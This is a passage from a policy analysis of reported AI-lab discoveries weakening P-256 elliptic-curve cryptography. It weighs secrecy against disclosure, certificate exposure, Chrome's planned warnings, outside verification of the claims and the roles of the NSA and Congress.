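Bruce Schneier wrote on 4 December that a trusted source had told him P-256 was broken, but he did not know the details and warned that "broken" has several technical meanings (reported in Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يكشف نقاط ضعف في تشفير الإنترنت.. والتفاصيل محجوبة*). Asked which systems were at risk, Prince told people to include everything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

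Some of the relevant mathematics is already public. In late October, a team in Bochum, Germany, published an algorithm for ordinary computers that attacks elliptic curves in about 2^O(b/(log b)^¼) steps, where b is the key length in bits. Older general methods need about 2^(b/2) steps, so the new algorithm is faster for long enough keys. But at 256 bits, the fourth root of log b is only about 1.7 (using base-2 logarithms), and the "O" stands for an unspecified constant that could outweigh the gain, so the result does not show how hard it is to break P-256.

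The Bochum team built on work from earlier that month, when OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. Researchers outside the two companies can therefore reach similar results, so secrecy may work only for a limited time.

### Disclosing a flaw that no single company can repair

Coordinated disclosure works best when one software maker can fix the flaw before the public hears about it. When the flaw is in the mathematics of encryption, researchers have no single maker to tell. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot change the algorithms in every browser, phone and payment terminal.

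Such a flaw could have wide effects through web certificates, the signed documents that prove to a browser that a site is genuine. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them, and attackers who recovered an authority's secret key could forge certificates and impersonate many sites. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that issuers using P-256 keys signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million new certificates counted in November, or 27.5%. Researchers found certificates that depended on such keys at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the FBI.

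The web has made more progress on encryption than on signatures. Post-quantum encryption already protects 52% of the secure connections that Firefox starts, but no publicly trusted authority issues post-quantum certificates yet. Old equipment makes the change harder still, because an attacker who has broken an old key can deceive any router or car that still trusts it, even after newer devices have switched to new keys.

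Too many people must make these changes to keep a secret, so the companies and the government told the public what to do without explaining exactly why. This approach works better here than it would for most software flaws, because the remedy already exists and people can adopt it without knowing what is wrong. But attackers can learn from the repairs, since they will know where to look once browser makers start to abandon P-256. The repairs also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded.

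### Google's part

Google signed the statement of 2 December but not the one of 5 December, and it has not announced a comparable discovery. Its main contribution has been a change to its Chrome browser, which from 15 March 2027 will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an authority's P-256 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. Few sites can do without Chrome's users, so Google needs no law to enforce this.

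Google cited "increased urgency" but did not link the change to the other companies' findings. It may have had its own reasons. Earlier in 2026, it published research that sharply lowered the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda's *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* explained this at the time.

But quantum computers don't fully explain this. Google's certificate authority is replacing some of its P-256 certificates with RSA ones, and a quantum computer could break RSA too. The switch makes more sense if Google expects trouble with P-256 before such computers arrive. It is unknown whether Google learned something from OpenAI, Anthropic or the government.

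### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Publishing the methods now would help attackers while most organisations still use the weak systems. If the flaw affects signatures, criminals could impersonate a bank or send out a false software update. OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that stopping the research would not make anyone safer, because other laboratories could make the same discoveries. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from doing their own. Knodel, discussing the lattice papers, thought responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and blamed much of the panic on people who speculated before publication.

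The mathematician Elliot Glazer drew the opposite lesson from the same papers, arguing that Anthropic had caused unnecessary panic by keeping a harmless result secret for weeks. There was a precedent in 2015, when the NSA issued a statement calling for post-quantum cryptography. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes write in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that the statement's wording and timing puzzled many people and led to speculation about elliptic curves. Menezes is now among the cryptographers who suspect that P-256 is the problem, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

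Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to repair first. US agencies have an extra year to replace signatures because officials were planning for quantum computers. A spy could record messages today and read them with a future quantum computer, but a forged signature is useful only while people still trust the key. If ordinary computers can already forge signatures, the extra year is a mistake. A hospital with money for only one upgrade needs to know whether they can, but the warnings omit this information.

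The companies and officials who know the details can also favour some organisations over others. Cloudflare received a briefing, but Mozilla, which has to protect everyone who uses Firefox, did not learn what the discoveries were. Investors also had to guess whether the elliptic-curve signatures that Bitcoin relies on were at risk. Bitcoin's price on 5 December was more than 25% below its 1 December close, and anyone who knew about the risk could have profited. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but the companies have not disclosed how many people have access to the findings.

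Independent experts could check the work without publishing it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can test whether it recovers keys. A claimed speed-up is much harder to check. If OpenAI and Anthropic can recover keys, they could solve a challenge set by outsiders and hand over only the answer. If they have only a speed-up, a few outside cryptographers could review the proof in confidence, as they did for the lattice papers.

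The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. This would give everyone a better idea of what is still safe. But a list of the systems that resisted would also suggest which ones did not, so the companies might have to delay sharing it until the weak systems are out of use.

### Working with the government

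OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". This worked better for the public than OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach, since a warning came before any known attack. But reporting these weaknesses was also easier for the companies, because they had found a flaw in mathematics that everyone used and did not have to admit a failure of their own. They say they reported it promptly, but outsiders cannot check this because the companies withhold the dates.

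Government involvement gave the warning more authority and extended it beyond the companies' customers. The NSA also briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation is useful because he does not work for any of the companies, but he did not publish evidence that independent cryptographers could examine.

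The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American secrets may help it read foreign ones. Before the warning, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had suspected that AI companies were hiding such discoveries or selling them to the government. The NSA's public call to replace weak systems counts against the idea that it wanted to keep them in use. But the agency helped decide how much the public would learn, and it may have had a reason to want less disclosed.

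Congress could provide a check on both the agency and the companies. On 30 November, hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies. They wanted to know whether advanced AI could break encryption and what agencies would need in order to protect their networks. In a classified briefing, members of Congress could ask which systems are weak and when the companies reported the weaknesses, without revealing the answers to attackers.
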